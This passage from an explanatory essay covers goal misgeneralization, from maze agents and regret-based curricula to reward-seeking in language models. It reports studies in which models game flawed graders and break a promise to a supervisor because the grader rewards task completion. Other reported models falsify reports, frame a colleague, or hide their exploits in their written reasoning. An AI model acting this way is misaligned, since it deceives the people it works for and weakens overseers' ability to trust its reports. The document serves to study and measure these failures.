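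When GPT-5.4 mini was told to reproduce the bug first and to leave the code alone if there was nothing to fix, it correctly made no change in 88.5% of cases where the bug was already gone, up from 60.5%. So it could often tell that the bug was gone when it had permission to stop. But with the same instruction, it also left the code alone in 94% of cases where an earlier patch had not fully fixed the bug, up from 77%. The instruction seems to have made the agent more passive, not better at telling the two situations apart.

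When training data fits two goals equally well, a language model's earlier training on text can influence which one it learns. A newly initialized maze agent has no earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used this influence to choose which value a model would learn. They first trained one copy of a model on synthetic documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by affordability, and another copy on documents that explained them by American values. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations that expressed these preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, and that fitted either explanation. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American political opinions.

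This suggests that developers can teach a model the intended goal by explaining it, even when the training examples don't distinguish it from a proxy. The effect may not last through heavy reinforcement learning, however. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, one copy of a model was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, and another on as many about systems that behave badly. After the usual training in mathematics and coding, the two copies behaved much the same on most tests of chat and agent behaviour. The results don't directly conflict, because OpenAI used stories about fictional AI systems, while Li and colleagues used explanations of specific principles followed by matching examples.

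The meaning of a proxy also matters. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) examined agents that learned to call a tool whenever a superficial cue appeared in the prompt, whether or not the task needed the tool. How readily they learned this depended partly on how well the cue's meaning fitted the tool. Maze agents don't associate cues with meanings before training, so the proxies they learn may be a poor guide to those that language models learn.

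Language models may also differ in which goal they learn when the training data fit both the proxy and the intended goal. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) took copies of a model from different points in its initial training and fine-tuned each on the same examples of insecure code. Some copies became more misaligned on unrelated questions and others became slightly safer, and the effect switched direction repeatedly over the course of the initial training. A developer who finds that a model has learned the intended goal would have to check again after retraining it, even with the same data.

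## How often must training separate the proxy from the goal?

When a proxy and the intended goal score equally well in training, a developer who can't predict which one the agent will learn can add levels where the proxy fails. Even one such level makes the intended goal strictly better on average. But if it is one level in a million, the advantage is tiny, and training may end before it has any effect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked out when rare levels can fail to correct a proxy, and tested their result in small mazes.

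### From a training share to a deployment share

Levels can be classified by comparing the best policies for the proxy goal with the best policies for the intended goal. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, so training there never penalizes an agent for pursuing the proxy perfectly. A level is *C*-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than *C* short of the best possible return on the intended goal, where returns range from 0 to 1.

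The words "at least one" matter in odd cases, such as when shelves block every route to the dock. All policies are then equally bad at reaching it, so a robot that stands still counts as optimal for the proxy. The level therefore meets the definition of distinguishing, but a real dock-seeking robot might bump into the parcel while looking for a way through.

In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, the share of *C*-distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in deployment. All other levels in both distributions are non-distinguishing. The shift is worrying when α is close to zero and β is close to one, as when a robot trains with 1% of parcels on shelves and then works in a warehouse where 90% are.

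### Why average return can leave the proxy in place

Ordinary training only approximately maximizes average return. Suppose it can stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show in their first theorem that if α is at most ε, one of these policies pursues the proxy perfectly in every level and falls more than β × *C* short of the best intended return in deployment.

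The proof constructs this policy. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels, because the best behaviour for the proxy there is also the best for the intended goal. It loses at most one point in each of the remaining levels, which make up a share α of training, so its average training loss is at most α. In deployment, it loses more than *C* in a share β of the levels.

In the warehouse example, the dock-seeking robot earns 0 in the 1% of training levels where the parcel is on a shelf and 1 in the rest, so its average return is 0.99. A parcel-seeking robot averages 1. If training can stop 0.01 short of the optimum, it can produce either robot. In the real warehouse, the dock-seeking robot's average return is 0.10.

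Raising α just above ε may not be enough, because a robot that pursues the proxy may lose less than a full point per level. If it pursues the proxy in every distinguishing level and loses more than *C* each time, its average training loss is above α × *C*. Approximate training therefore rules it out once α × *C* reaches ε. With ε at 0.01 and *C* at 0.2, the theorem permits the proxy when α is 1% and excludes it when α is 5%. Between those values, whether training rules out the proxy depends on how much the robot actually loses by pursuing it.

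The theorem describes what training may produce, but not what it will produce or how long a correction takes. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analyse a toy model that includes time. The agent is a weighted mixture of fixed policies, and training changes only the weights, by following the gradient of average reward. They prove that every policy with less than the highest average reward eventually loses all its weight. If several policies tie for the highest average reward and some other policy does worse, the tied policies that started with more weight extend their lead over the other tied policies.

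With two policies in the mixture, the logarithm of the ratio between their weights changes at a rate of 2*w*₁*w*₂Δ, where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights and Δ is the difference in average reward. For the two robots, Δ equals α, the share of shelf levels. Cutting that share from 1% to 0.1% therefore makes any given change in the weights take ten times as long, and with no shelf levels the weights don't change. Training a real network also changes the policies themselves, so this is a rough guide at best.

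### What minimax regret rules out

Regret is the difference between the best achievable return in a level and the return the agent gets there. Under the minimax regret objective, an adversary chooses the distribution of levels on which a policy's regret is highest, and training aims to find the policy whose maximum regret is lowest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in their second theorem that any policy within ε of the best solution to this problem is also within ε of the best average return in deployment, regardless of the shares α and β.

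The agent can see which level it is in, so a single policy can act optimally in every level, with zero regret. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has regret of at most ε in every level. Its average regret over any mixture of levels is also at most ε. The dock-seeking robot has a regret of 1 when the parcel is on a shelf, so this objective excludes it even if that happens in only one level in a billion. With ε at 0.01, the robot that training produces earns at least 0.99 in the real warehouse.

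Conversely, a policy that stays within ε of optimal under every distribution of levels must be an approximate minimax regret policy. A developer who wants protection against every shift within the level space therefore needs such a policy, whatever training method they use.

The guarantee weakens if the agent can't see everything about the level. Suppose some levels hide the parcel behind one of two identical doors, and the robot has time to open only one. The best return in each level is 1, because some policy opens the right door. But a robot that can't tell the levels apart has a worst-case regret of at least 0.5. The adversary can always get 0.5 from these levels, so the objective doesn't train the robot to reduce its regret in the shelf levels below 0.5. Beukman, Coward and colleagues describe this limitation in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*: once the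 agent reaches the bound on all levels, the adversary samples only levels where regret can't fall further. Partial views are normal for robots with cameras and for agents that can't inspect a whole database.

Having the adversary pick the levels with the lowest return fails because some levels are impossible. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it in a maze with cheese, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the adversary's levels under most training distributions, compared with about 18% of the levels from the ordinary generator. The agents didn't become competent even in ordinary levels. An adversary that selects for high regret doesn't pick impossible levels, because they have no regret.

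### Three mazes

The experiments used mazes of 13 by 13 squares, in which a mouse collects cheese or opens chests. For each task, Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote one generator for non-distinguishing levels and another for levels that mostly distinguish the two goals. They mixed the two, with α ranging from 0.001% to 10%, and added runs at 0% and 100% for comparison. They tested each agent only on distinguishing levels.

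| Maze | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels | Share that domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | cheese in the top left corner | cheese anywhere | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | cheese and dish on the same square | cheese and dish placed separately | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | about 10% |

Below these shares, agents trained with domain randomization still did well in non-distinguishing levels. In distinguishing levels they went to the corner, collected the dish or hoarded keys, so they had kept their skills but were pursuing the proxy.

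Each training step used 256 mazes in parallel, so a run of 200 million time steps covered about 1.6 million mazes. When 1% of mazes had the cheese away from the corner, the agents saw about 16,000 of them, which was still too few for reliable learning. In a typical batch, two or three mazes penalized going to the corner and more than 250 rewarded it. At 0.1%, about three quarters of the batches contained no maze with the cheese away from the corner.

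These thresholds varied between environments and were higher when the proxy was more conspicuous. In CoinRun, 2% was enough for a large improvement. The dish had an artificial advantage, because six of the nine grids of numbers that made up the agent's input showed the dish's position and only one showed the cheese's. When the researchers removed the five extra copies, even domain randomization became fairly robust at small shares.

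Longer training helped a little. In the dish maze with a share of 0.1%, domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing after the first 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps left it less robust than most of the regret-based methods were after 200 million. This fits the toy model of Barzdukas and colleagues, in which a tenfold drop in the share should require about ten times as much training.

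### Finding and repeating rare levels

Nobody can run the ideal adversary, which would have to search all possible levels for the worst one. Unsupervised environment design methods approximate it by changing the training levels as the agent learns. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes domain randomization as the special case where the program that chooses the levels assigns them all the same value.

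Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two such methods. Prioritized level replay keeps a buffer of 4,096 levels. Some of the time, it draws new levels from the ordinary generator, estimates the agent's regret in each and keeps those with the highest estimates. The rest of the time, it trains the agent on levels from the buffer. If the mouse always runs to the corner, a maze with the cheese elsewhere gets a high regret estimate, so it stays in the buffer and the mouse trains on it repeatedly. Once the mouse has learned to fetch that cheese, the estimate falls and other levels replace the maze.

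The other method, ACCEL, also edits the levels it has just used for training and keeps the edited versions that produce high regret. In the main experiments, an edit could add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting point, but it couldn't move the cheese relative to the corner or the dish, or change the numbers of keys and chests. So ACCEL could turn one distinguishing maze into many similar ones, but it couldn't turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one.

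In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method generalized correctly when 1% of training levels separated the proxy from the goal, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact knowledge of the best possible return was the most robust combination, succeeding in all three mazes at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. At that share, random sampling would produce only about 16 distinguishing mazes in a run of 200 million steps. Training this way took roughly twice the computing time, mostly to score levels. Some trained policies still failed at particular cheese positions.

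An algorithm that solved each maze gave the exact best possible return, but such an algorithm isn't available for most real tasks. The practical alternative was to estimate the best possible return as the highest the agent had ever achieved in that level. This worked reasonably well in the cheese mazes but failed in Keys and Chests. Suppose the agent could open three chests in a level but spends so long collecting keys that it has never opened more than one. If it now opens one every time, its estimated regret is zero, so the adversary discards the level even though the agent badly needs to train on it.

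High returns are hard to reach by luck when chests are scarce, so the estimate was biased against the levels that separated the goals. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomization because it multiplied the wrong levels.

### When no training level separates the goals

When the share of distinguishing levels is zero, prioritized replay and the restricted version of ACCEL both fail because there are no such levels to find or copy. This is consistent with Theorem 2, which assumes an adversary that can reach every level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then changed ACCEL's final edit so that it moved the cheese to a random square or, in Keys and Chests, made either keys or chests scarce with equal probability. Even at a share of zero, this version filled its buffer with distinguishing levels with either regret estimator, and it could prevent goal misgeneralization.

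The adversary needed only the ability to move the cheese and a reward that showed when the mouse had missed it, so nobody had to identify the corner as a proxy. But the researchers chose to make the cheese's position editable. An edit can't change a factor that isn't part of the level's description, such as a worn patch of floor that the simulator always draws in front of the dock.

Another variant moved the cheese in its final edit but returned it to the corner with probability 1 − α. It did worse than the version that couldn't move the cheese. When distinguishing levels are rare, nearly every edited copy of one becomes an ordinary level, so the edits undo what the method has found. An editor that reproduces the generator's distribution can therefore do worse than one that never changes the important factor.

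### Counting environments and weighing levels

The invariance theorems are stated in terms of the number of environments, and they assume unlimited data from each one and exact optimization. Both assumptions remove the problem that appeared in the mazes. No environment is rare when the data from each is unlimited. Exact optimization makes ε zero, so Theorem 1 applies only when α is also zero, which is the ambiguity that Friedl and colleagues describe.

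The three warehouses with spurious means of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) satisfied the condition for finding the shape score. Suppose a developer collects ten million labelled samples, but only 10,000 come from the second warehouse and 10,000 from the third. Invariant-feature subspace recovery calculates a separate mean for each warehouse. If the variance is 1, 10,000 samples determine each mean to within about 0.01, so the method still finds the shape score easily. In the pooled data, the average dock score for spots with parcels is 0.999, and without the second warehouse it would be 1. The variation is non-degenerate but far too rare to have much effect on pooled training.

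Methods that use environment labels give rare environments more weight than their share of the training data. Regret-based selection has a similar effect without labels, because it repeats the levels where the agent does badly.

A high share of distinguishing levels, α, doesn't make the variation non-degenerate, because α is measured for one proxy at a time. If the yellow light follows every parcel to its shelf, α is zero for light-seeking, however high it is for dock-seeking. An adversary that chooses high-regret levels but can't separate the light from the parcel will never correct the light-seeking robot, because the robot has no regret in any level the adversary can choose. Theorem 2's guarantee covers shifts within the space of available levels, but not a warehouse outside it. Developers can raise α for several proxies at once by varying the relevant factors independently.

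If an accidental regularity fails in only one of a pipeline's 526 practice apps, training separates that proxy from the goal in about 0.2% of the apps. Domain randomization needed a much larger share in each of the three mazes. Language models learn differently from small maze agents, so this doesn't prove that such a regularity would survive training, but it is a good reason not to count a proxy as eliminated because it failed once.

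### Evidence from language models

The closest test on language models starts with no training questions that separate the proxy from the goal, then raises their share. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained ten models by reinforcement learning. In the biased version, the right answer was always option A, so solving the problem and choosing A earned the same reward. They tested the models on questions with the options shuffled.

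Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time after this training and got 26% of the questions right, compared with about 67% after training on shuffled options. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems, so models differed in whether they followed the proxy or the goal.

Many of the wrong answers followed correct mathematics. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated the answer as 2, which was option D, and then chose A. A language-model judge found this mismatch in about 66% of that model's answers. A stricter check, which only compared the final number in the reasoning with the correct one, found it in 19%. The true rate is uncertain, but even 19% means that the model could often solve the problem and didn't use its solution to choose an option.

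Mishra and colleagues then trained for another 200 steps with shuffled options, which put the correct answer somewhere other than A in about three quarters of the questions, a far higher share than any of the mazes needed. Some models recovered almost completely and others didn't. Two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A in about 84% of 50 questions on other subjects, compared with 24% to 32% for models trained on shuffled options from the start. On a single test prompt about choosing a career, when the harmful option was A, this model picked "killing people" over honest work in 84% of samples after the biased training and 70% after the correction. It never did so when the harmful option was B.

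So the timing of distinguishing levels matters as well as their share at the end of training. A developer who adds them late has to undo the agent's habit of pursuing the proxy as well as teach the right goal, and the correction may not carry over to other kinds of task.

A very small share of training examples can also have a large effect. *Countdown-Code* (2026) fine-tuned models on about 15,600 examples, 1.2% of which demonstrated ways to exploit an imperfect reward. Models that hadn't learned to exploit it by themselves then did so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two of them reached rates of 80% to 90%, though Llama 3.1-8B stayed near zero. The rare examples mattered because the later reward favoured what they demonstrated. There is no such later reward to amplify the effect of a rare level in which pursuing the intended goal earns slightly more on average.

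Researchers have applied regret-based selection to larger models, but so far only to build skills. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had one language model both write practice environments as programs and learn to solve them. They estimated regret as the model's average reward with a hint minus its average reward without one, which doesn't require knowing the best possible return. A 30-billion-parameter model's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 50.2 to 58.3, compared with 53.0 after training on the best fixed set of environments.

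Abdel Sadek and colleagues had argued that this approach should improve as AI systems do, since a more capable system is a more capable adversary. The results offer some support. The estimated regret stayed positive for the largest model, but it was negative for long stretches for the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, even though true regret can't be negative. A positive estimate may still be wrong. Liu and colleagues also didn't test which goals their models had learned, and a hint exposes a proxy only if it points towards what the agent has been ignoring. For example, a hint about the fastest route to the dock wouldn't help a robot that should be at shelf 7.

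A further difficulty is that these systems favour levels the agent solves only some of the time. In SPADE, regret made up only 40% of the reward for writing an environment, and the other 60% favoured environments that the model solved between 40% and 60% of the time. *Dreaming in Code* selects levels by learnability, which has a similar effect. An agent that always follows the proxy never solves a level where the proxy earns nothing, so such a level scores badly on learnability and on SPADE's solve-rate measure, even though its regret is as high as possible.

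SPADE's training algorithm compares several attempts at the same task, and if all of them earn the same reward, it has nothing to reinforce. A robot that drives to the empty dock 16 times out of 16 learns nothing from the level, however often the adversary repeats it. The most useful levels may be those where the parcel lies just beside the usual route, so the robot sometimes finds it by accident. Designers would then have to move the parcel further away as the robot improves.

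In *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), a language model redesigns its own environment generator after each stage of training, using summaries of its behaviour and its failures on validation tasks. Like the version of ACCEL that could move the cheese, the model can change which kinds of level exist. But if the validation tasks tie the proxy to the goal in the same way as the training tasks, following the proxy causes no failures on them, and the summaries give the model no reason to separate the two in its next generator.

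All of this depends on the reward being correct in the levels that separate the goals. If the reward comes from the pressure plate at the dock, the robot that fetches the parcel from shelf 7 is the one measured as having regret. An adversary that selects levels for high regret will then fill the buffer with levels that train that robot to go back to the dock.

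## Can varied tasks separate doing the task from satisfying the grader?

If the developer replaced the pressure plate with a better grader, such as a camera that checks whether the robot is holding the parcel, the robot's points would still come from a grader in every level. A grader also scores every task when a language model trains on coding, travel bookings and medical questions. "Satisfy the grader" is therefore a proxy goal that is present alongside the intended goal in every task, whatever the designer varies.

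An agent that pursues this proxy is reward-seeking, meaning it chooses its behaviour according to what it believes its grader rewards. High reward alone isn't evidence of reward-seeking, since the agent that ran past the coin had earned plenty of reward in training without any concept of a grader. Language models can have such a concept. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an intermediate version of OpenAI's o3 model. The user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

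### If the grader is always right

If the camera never makes a mistake, a robot that seeks parcels and a robot that seeks the camera's approval earn the same points for the same actions in every level. The share of levels that distinguish them is therefore zero, wherever the designer puts the parcels, the dock or the light. This makes Friedl and colleagues' ambiguity harder to remove than it was for the dock, where the designer only had to move the parcel. To separate the parcel from the camera's approval, the designer has to make the camera judge wrongly in some levels.

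Højmark and colleagues make the same point about language models. They warn that adding training inputs where the proxy and the goal diverge may not work against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward gets high reward, so training cannot penalize its strategy.

The two robots can still behave differently after training, when the camera is switched off or someone installs a worse one. A reward-seeker's behavior would then be hard to predict. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) considers it plausible that such a model would act as though it were still in training, and so might go on behaving well. But a model that gives less weight to reward when it thinks nobody is grading it would act more on its other motives, which could make its behavior better or worse.

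### If the grader is sometimes wrong

A grader's mistakes create levels that separate doing the task from satisfying the grader, but the reward in those levels favours satisfying the grader. Suppose a developer trains a coding model with three graders that have the following error rates.

| Grader | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 98% | 1% |
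| Sparse tests | 98% | 20% |
| Language-model judge | 85% | 30% |

A correct solution usually earns the reward, but how often varies between the three graders. A solution that the grader accepts always earns it. By the theorems' definitions, the grader's acceptance is therefore the invariant feature and correctness is a spurious one. A perfect invariance method would keep acceptance, which is the feature the developer doesn't want. Adding tasks with other imperfect graders would add evidence for keeping it.

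This reversal is an inference from the definitions, and the theorems don't cover agents that model their graders. It is also partly true by construction, since the reward is the grader's verdict. The model must predict that verdict before it acts. If its predictions are right 95% of the time for tests and 60% of the time for the judge, the feature it can use, its prediction, also varies in accuracy between graders. Reward-seeking should therefore become more attractive as models get better at predicting graders. Random grader errors don't help a reward-seeker, because it can't predict them.

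A model can also learn the intended goal when the grader makes a few predictable errors. If the errors occur in 0.5% of tasks, a model that always does the task properly loses at most 0.005 of the average reward. Training that can stop 0.01 short of the optimum may well produce that model. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' first theorem, which explained how training could leave in place a proxy that rarely fails, here helps the developer. If the errors occur in 5% of tasks and the model loses a full point each time, its average loss is 0.05, and the 0.01 margin no longer protects the intended goal. Regret-based selection would remove that protection even at 0.5%, because it would find the tasks with grading errors and repeat them.

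Højmark and colleagues state the main conclusion without the theorems: when the grader's judgment differs from the developer's intent, training pushes directly against the intended action.

### Which goals does training strengthen?

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The Behavioral Selection Model for Predicting AI Motivations*, offer a more general account. They argue that a "cognitive pattern", a computation inside an AI that influences its actions, gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. They call a pattern a motivation if it favours whatever actions lead to a particular outcome, but they use the term only to predict behaviour.

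One of their examples is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from another model. An agent motivated to pass the correct tests would earn much of this reward, but it could earn more by also passing tests that contain errors and doing what the scoring model rates highly. So when the reward is flawed, training favours some other motivation over the one the developers intended.

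An agent with other motivations could also earn the maximum reward. It might seek reward for its own sake. It might have a long-term goal and seek reward to keep that goal in place until deployment, which is called scheming. Or it might have many narrow drives, each suited to some part of training, that together produce the best possible behaviour.

Variety in training matters to this account because a narrow drive helps only in the tasks it suits. Suppose training contains 500 kinds of task, each with its own shortcut. Success at one kind strengthens the shortcut for that kind, while success at any of the 500 can strengthen a general habit of working out what will earn reward. That habit still works on a new kind of task, for which the agent has no shortcut. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to the way language models learn general patterns that predict many texts instead of memorizing each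 one.

They also think the variety of incentives may be too small for this to happen. If developers use only a handful of reward functions, a separate drive for each could be enough. In the practice apps by Wang and colleagues, for example, the same kind of judge decided every reward, so a drive to please that judge would have worked in all of them. Using many different graders would rule out that narrow drive, but on this account it would also favour a broader drive to satisfy whichever grader is present.

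Redwood Research adds that reward-seeking is one of a family of motivations it calls fitness-seeking. One agent might seek the reward for the whole episode, the stretch of activity that shares a reward. Another might seek only the return on its current action, which is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. When the only reward comes at the end of an episode, as is standard for language models, these two agents behave identically in training. A third might seek influence over how the AI behaves in deployment, and would give up reward now if that made developers more likely to deploy it.

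Developers could try to tell reward-seekers from influence-seekers with an "honest test", which credibly offers the model high reward for doing something harmful or unproductive. In theory, a reward-seeker accepts even though it knows the developers will then retrain it, while an influence-seeker declines, but the model may not believe the offer. The essay also warns that developers who keep training away the motivations they notice may end up with ones that are harder to notice.

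These accounts predict which motivations training favours, but training may well produce others. Mallen and Shlegeris compare selection to evidence in Bayesian inference, where the result also depends on the prior. They don't expect training to push dangerously capable AIs all the way to optimal behaviour. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the Role of the Behavioral Selection Model* (2026), acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI's motivations might change when it reflects on them. It also argues that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, so it is worth finding out which motivation an AI has.

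### Changing beliefs instead of tasks

To tell whether a model is doing the task or satisfying the grader, researchers need cases where the behaviour that satisfies the grader differs from the behaviour the user or developer wants. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI produced such cases by changing what a model believed about its grader while keeping the tasks the same.

1. They chose a matter of coding style that has no right answer. One was whether to build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a for-loop. The others were whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether a program should handle errors gracefully or stop at once.
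2. A language model wrote thousands of news articles, memos and textbook passages about a fictional world. In this world, the grader that scores OpenAI's models in training rewards comprehensions, while another authority prefers loops. The other authority was either users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented EU law.
3. The researchers trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Each copy received about 9,200 documents. These described what the authorities rewarded or preferred and not how AI models behaved, so that the copies couldn't simply imitate an example.
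4. Both copies then did the same coding tasks, and the researchers counted how often each used comprehensions.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, calls the resulting measure the grader gap:

grader gap = rate(*G* rewards *f*, *D* prefers not-*f*) − rate(*G* rewards not-*f*, *D* prefers *f*)

Here *f* is the feature, *G* the grader, *D* the opposing authority, and each rate is how often the copy with those beliefs produces *f*. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the second in 60%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. The subtraction removes the copies' shared tendency to use comprehensions. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both authorities would have a gap near zero.

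For many comparisons, the researchers used log-odds instead of percentages, because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much further. A nine-point rise from 90% multiplies the odds by 11, while the same rise from 50% multiplies them by only 1.4.

The opposing authority addresses a problem in their early experiments. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents in which EU law favored comprehensions. The model wrote comprehensions because it concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law. Similarly, a model whose goal is to help users might adopt whatever the grader rewards, on the assumption that users want it too. Documents that explicitly give the other authority the opposite preference rule out this assumption.

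The researchers could have put the grader's preference in the prompt, but capable models can recognize such a prompt as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so its reward-seeking answer looked like loyalty to users.

The belief experiment keeps the task and the real grader the same and changes only the model's beliefs about what the grader and the other authority prefer. If the warehouse robot could read, one copy would learn that the points come from the dock but the manager wants the parcel, and the other would learn the reverse. Where each copy drives in the same warehouse would then show whether it follows the points or the manager. A thousand new coding tasks would not provide this contrast. In ordinary training, a model learns what its graders actually reward, which is also what the developers want where the graders are right,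 so new tasks change both together.

This works as a measurement but is harder to use as training. Suppose a developer rewards the copies whenever they side with the users against the grader described in their documents. The real grader now rewards siding with users, so a reward-seeker can earn full reward by learning this. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may change only a model's beliefs about what earns reward, but not its preferences.

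### Reward-seeking during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement-learning run that OpenAI used to improve o3's capabilities. The checkpoints had no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions of belief. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

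Averaged over all 14, the gap in the grader's favour trended upward from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the grader was set against users, the leadership or EU law. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to every authority in their documents.

The increase was clear for short Python problems and for a task that involved a promise, but the results were mixed for two other sets of tasks. The researchers concluded that the change was not explained by later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, or by their remembering more of them because they reasoned for longer. However, all the evidence for a rise during training comes from this one run, and most of the tasks were short and simple.

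The researchers also tested honesty, which matters more than quotation marks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that they needed to complete a coding task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
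|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint followed the grader in both directions. A copy that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern, and a copy that always kept its promises would have had low rates in both columns. In one transcript, the checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, but reasoned that its responses are usually graded on whether the tests pass. It then made the promise and broke it.

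The 87% was close to the rate before any documents, so the belief that graders reward completion had little effect. The late checkpoint may already have behaved as if graders rewarded completion. With the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its starting rate. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more salient in general, but this would affect both copies and doesn't explain why the gap was much larger for the late checkpoint. A second test, in which the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, also produced a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late one.

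### Does the measurement work?

To check the method on models with known loyalties, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the measured gaps always favoured the authority that the version was trained to please. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 points. The version trained to please users was less convincing, because it slightly favoured the grader on the three other sets of tasks. The researchers think this version's training was less successful because the original model already favoured the grader.

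A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, rather than Højmark and colleagues, had trained to reward-hack, or earn reward by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of solving the task. Both had learned to get past the tests that graded their code, and Højmark and colleagues' documents didn't mention these exploits. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, gpt-oss-120b's average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the reward-hacking one. Kimi K2.5's gap rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood separately had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more deeply.

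The check supports the measure and suggests that exploiting one kind of grader can make a model more responsive to graders in general. No test required these models to use comprehensions, but they wrote many more when they believed the grader rewarded comprehensions.

The absolute size of a gap is less certain than how much it changes between checkpoints. If the documents about the grader are slightly more convincing than those about users, every gap will be too large, but this bias should affect the early and late checkpoints alike. A gap of zero is also hard to interpret, because the model may not have used the planted beliefs. The researchers had to revise their documents many times before the models used these beliefs reliably, and even then the models didn't always recall them in complicated tasks.

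The method may also stop working as models improve. In the comments on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, the forum post presenting the paper, one of the researchers expected that more capable models, with a more coherent picture of the world, might recognize false documents.

### What spreads when a model exploits its grader

A model that learns to exploit a flawed grader might learn only a trick that works on that grader. Or it might learn to seek graders' approval in general, or start to misbehave in ways no grader rewarded. The evidence for the last possibility depends heavily on how researchers trained their models.

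The best-known result comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding environments that the company uses in production. According to the summary in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), the models that discovered how to exploit the grading later showed misaligned behaviour in unrelated evaluations.

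Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tested whether this held for models and training methods that anyone can inspect. They trained two sizes each of Olmo 3 and gpt-oss on competitive programming problems whose graders had three known flaws. In one setting, the prompt described the flaws and asked the model not to exploit them. In another, the researchers taught the model about the flaws beforehand with about 70,000 synthetic documents, and the prompt didn't mention them.

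With the prompt, all four models learned to exploit the graders under most settings, but with the documents only the two Olmo models did. Misalignment was much less consistent. The highest average scores across the misalignment tests were 4.0% to 6.4% with the prompt, and 5.7% to 12.8% for the Olmo models with the documents. Much of the increase with the documents came from one test, in which the model can frame a colleague. One version framed the colleague 65% of the time but scored no more than 5.5% on each of the other tests reported for it.

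The documents themselves may have caused some of this. They raised the misalignment scores of the larger Olmo and the larger gpt-oss before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found such an increase in their model. When Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, three of the four models became significantly more misaligned, and the fourth, the larger gpt-oss, became significantly less misaligned.

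They also found that a penalty for drifting away from the original model did not stop models from exploiting the graders, but made them pretend in their written reasoning to solve the problem. A developer who looked only at the reasoning would miss some of the exploitation. Models trained with the penalty were less misaligned in other tests than those that reasoned openly about the exploit.

Other researchers used reinforcement learning alone to train gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on a more varied set of flawed coding tasks, which no single trick could solve. The models were given no documents about the flaws. Both learned to exploit the graders, and did so more often than before in some unfamiliar tasks, but they showed almost no broader misalignment. They were most likely to exploit tasks that resembled their training or had an obvious scoring method, and they rarely searched an unfamiliar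 task for weaknesses. They seem to have learned a collection of tricks more than a general aim of satisfying graders.

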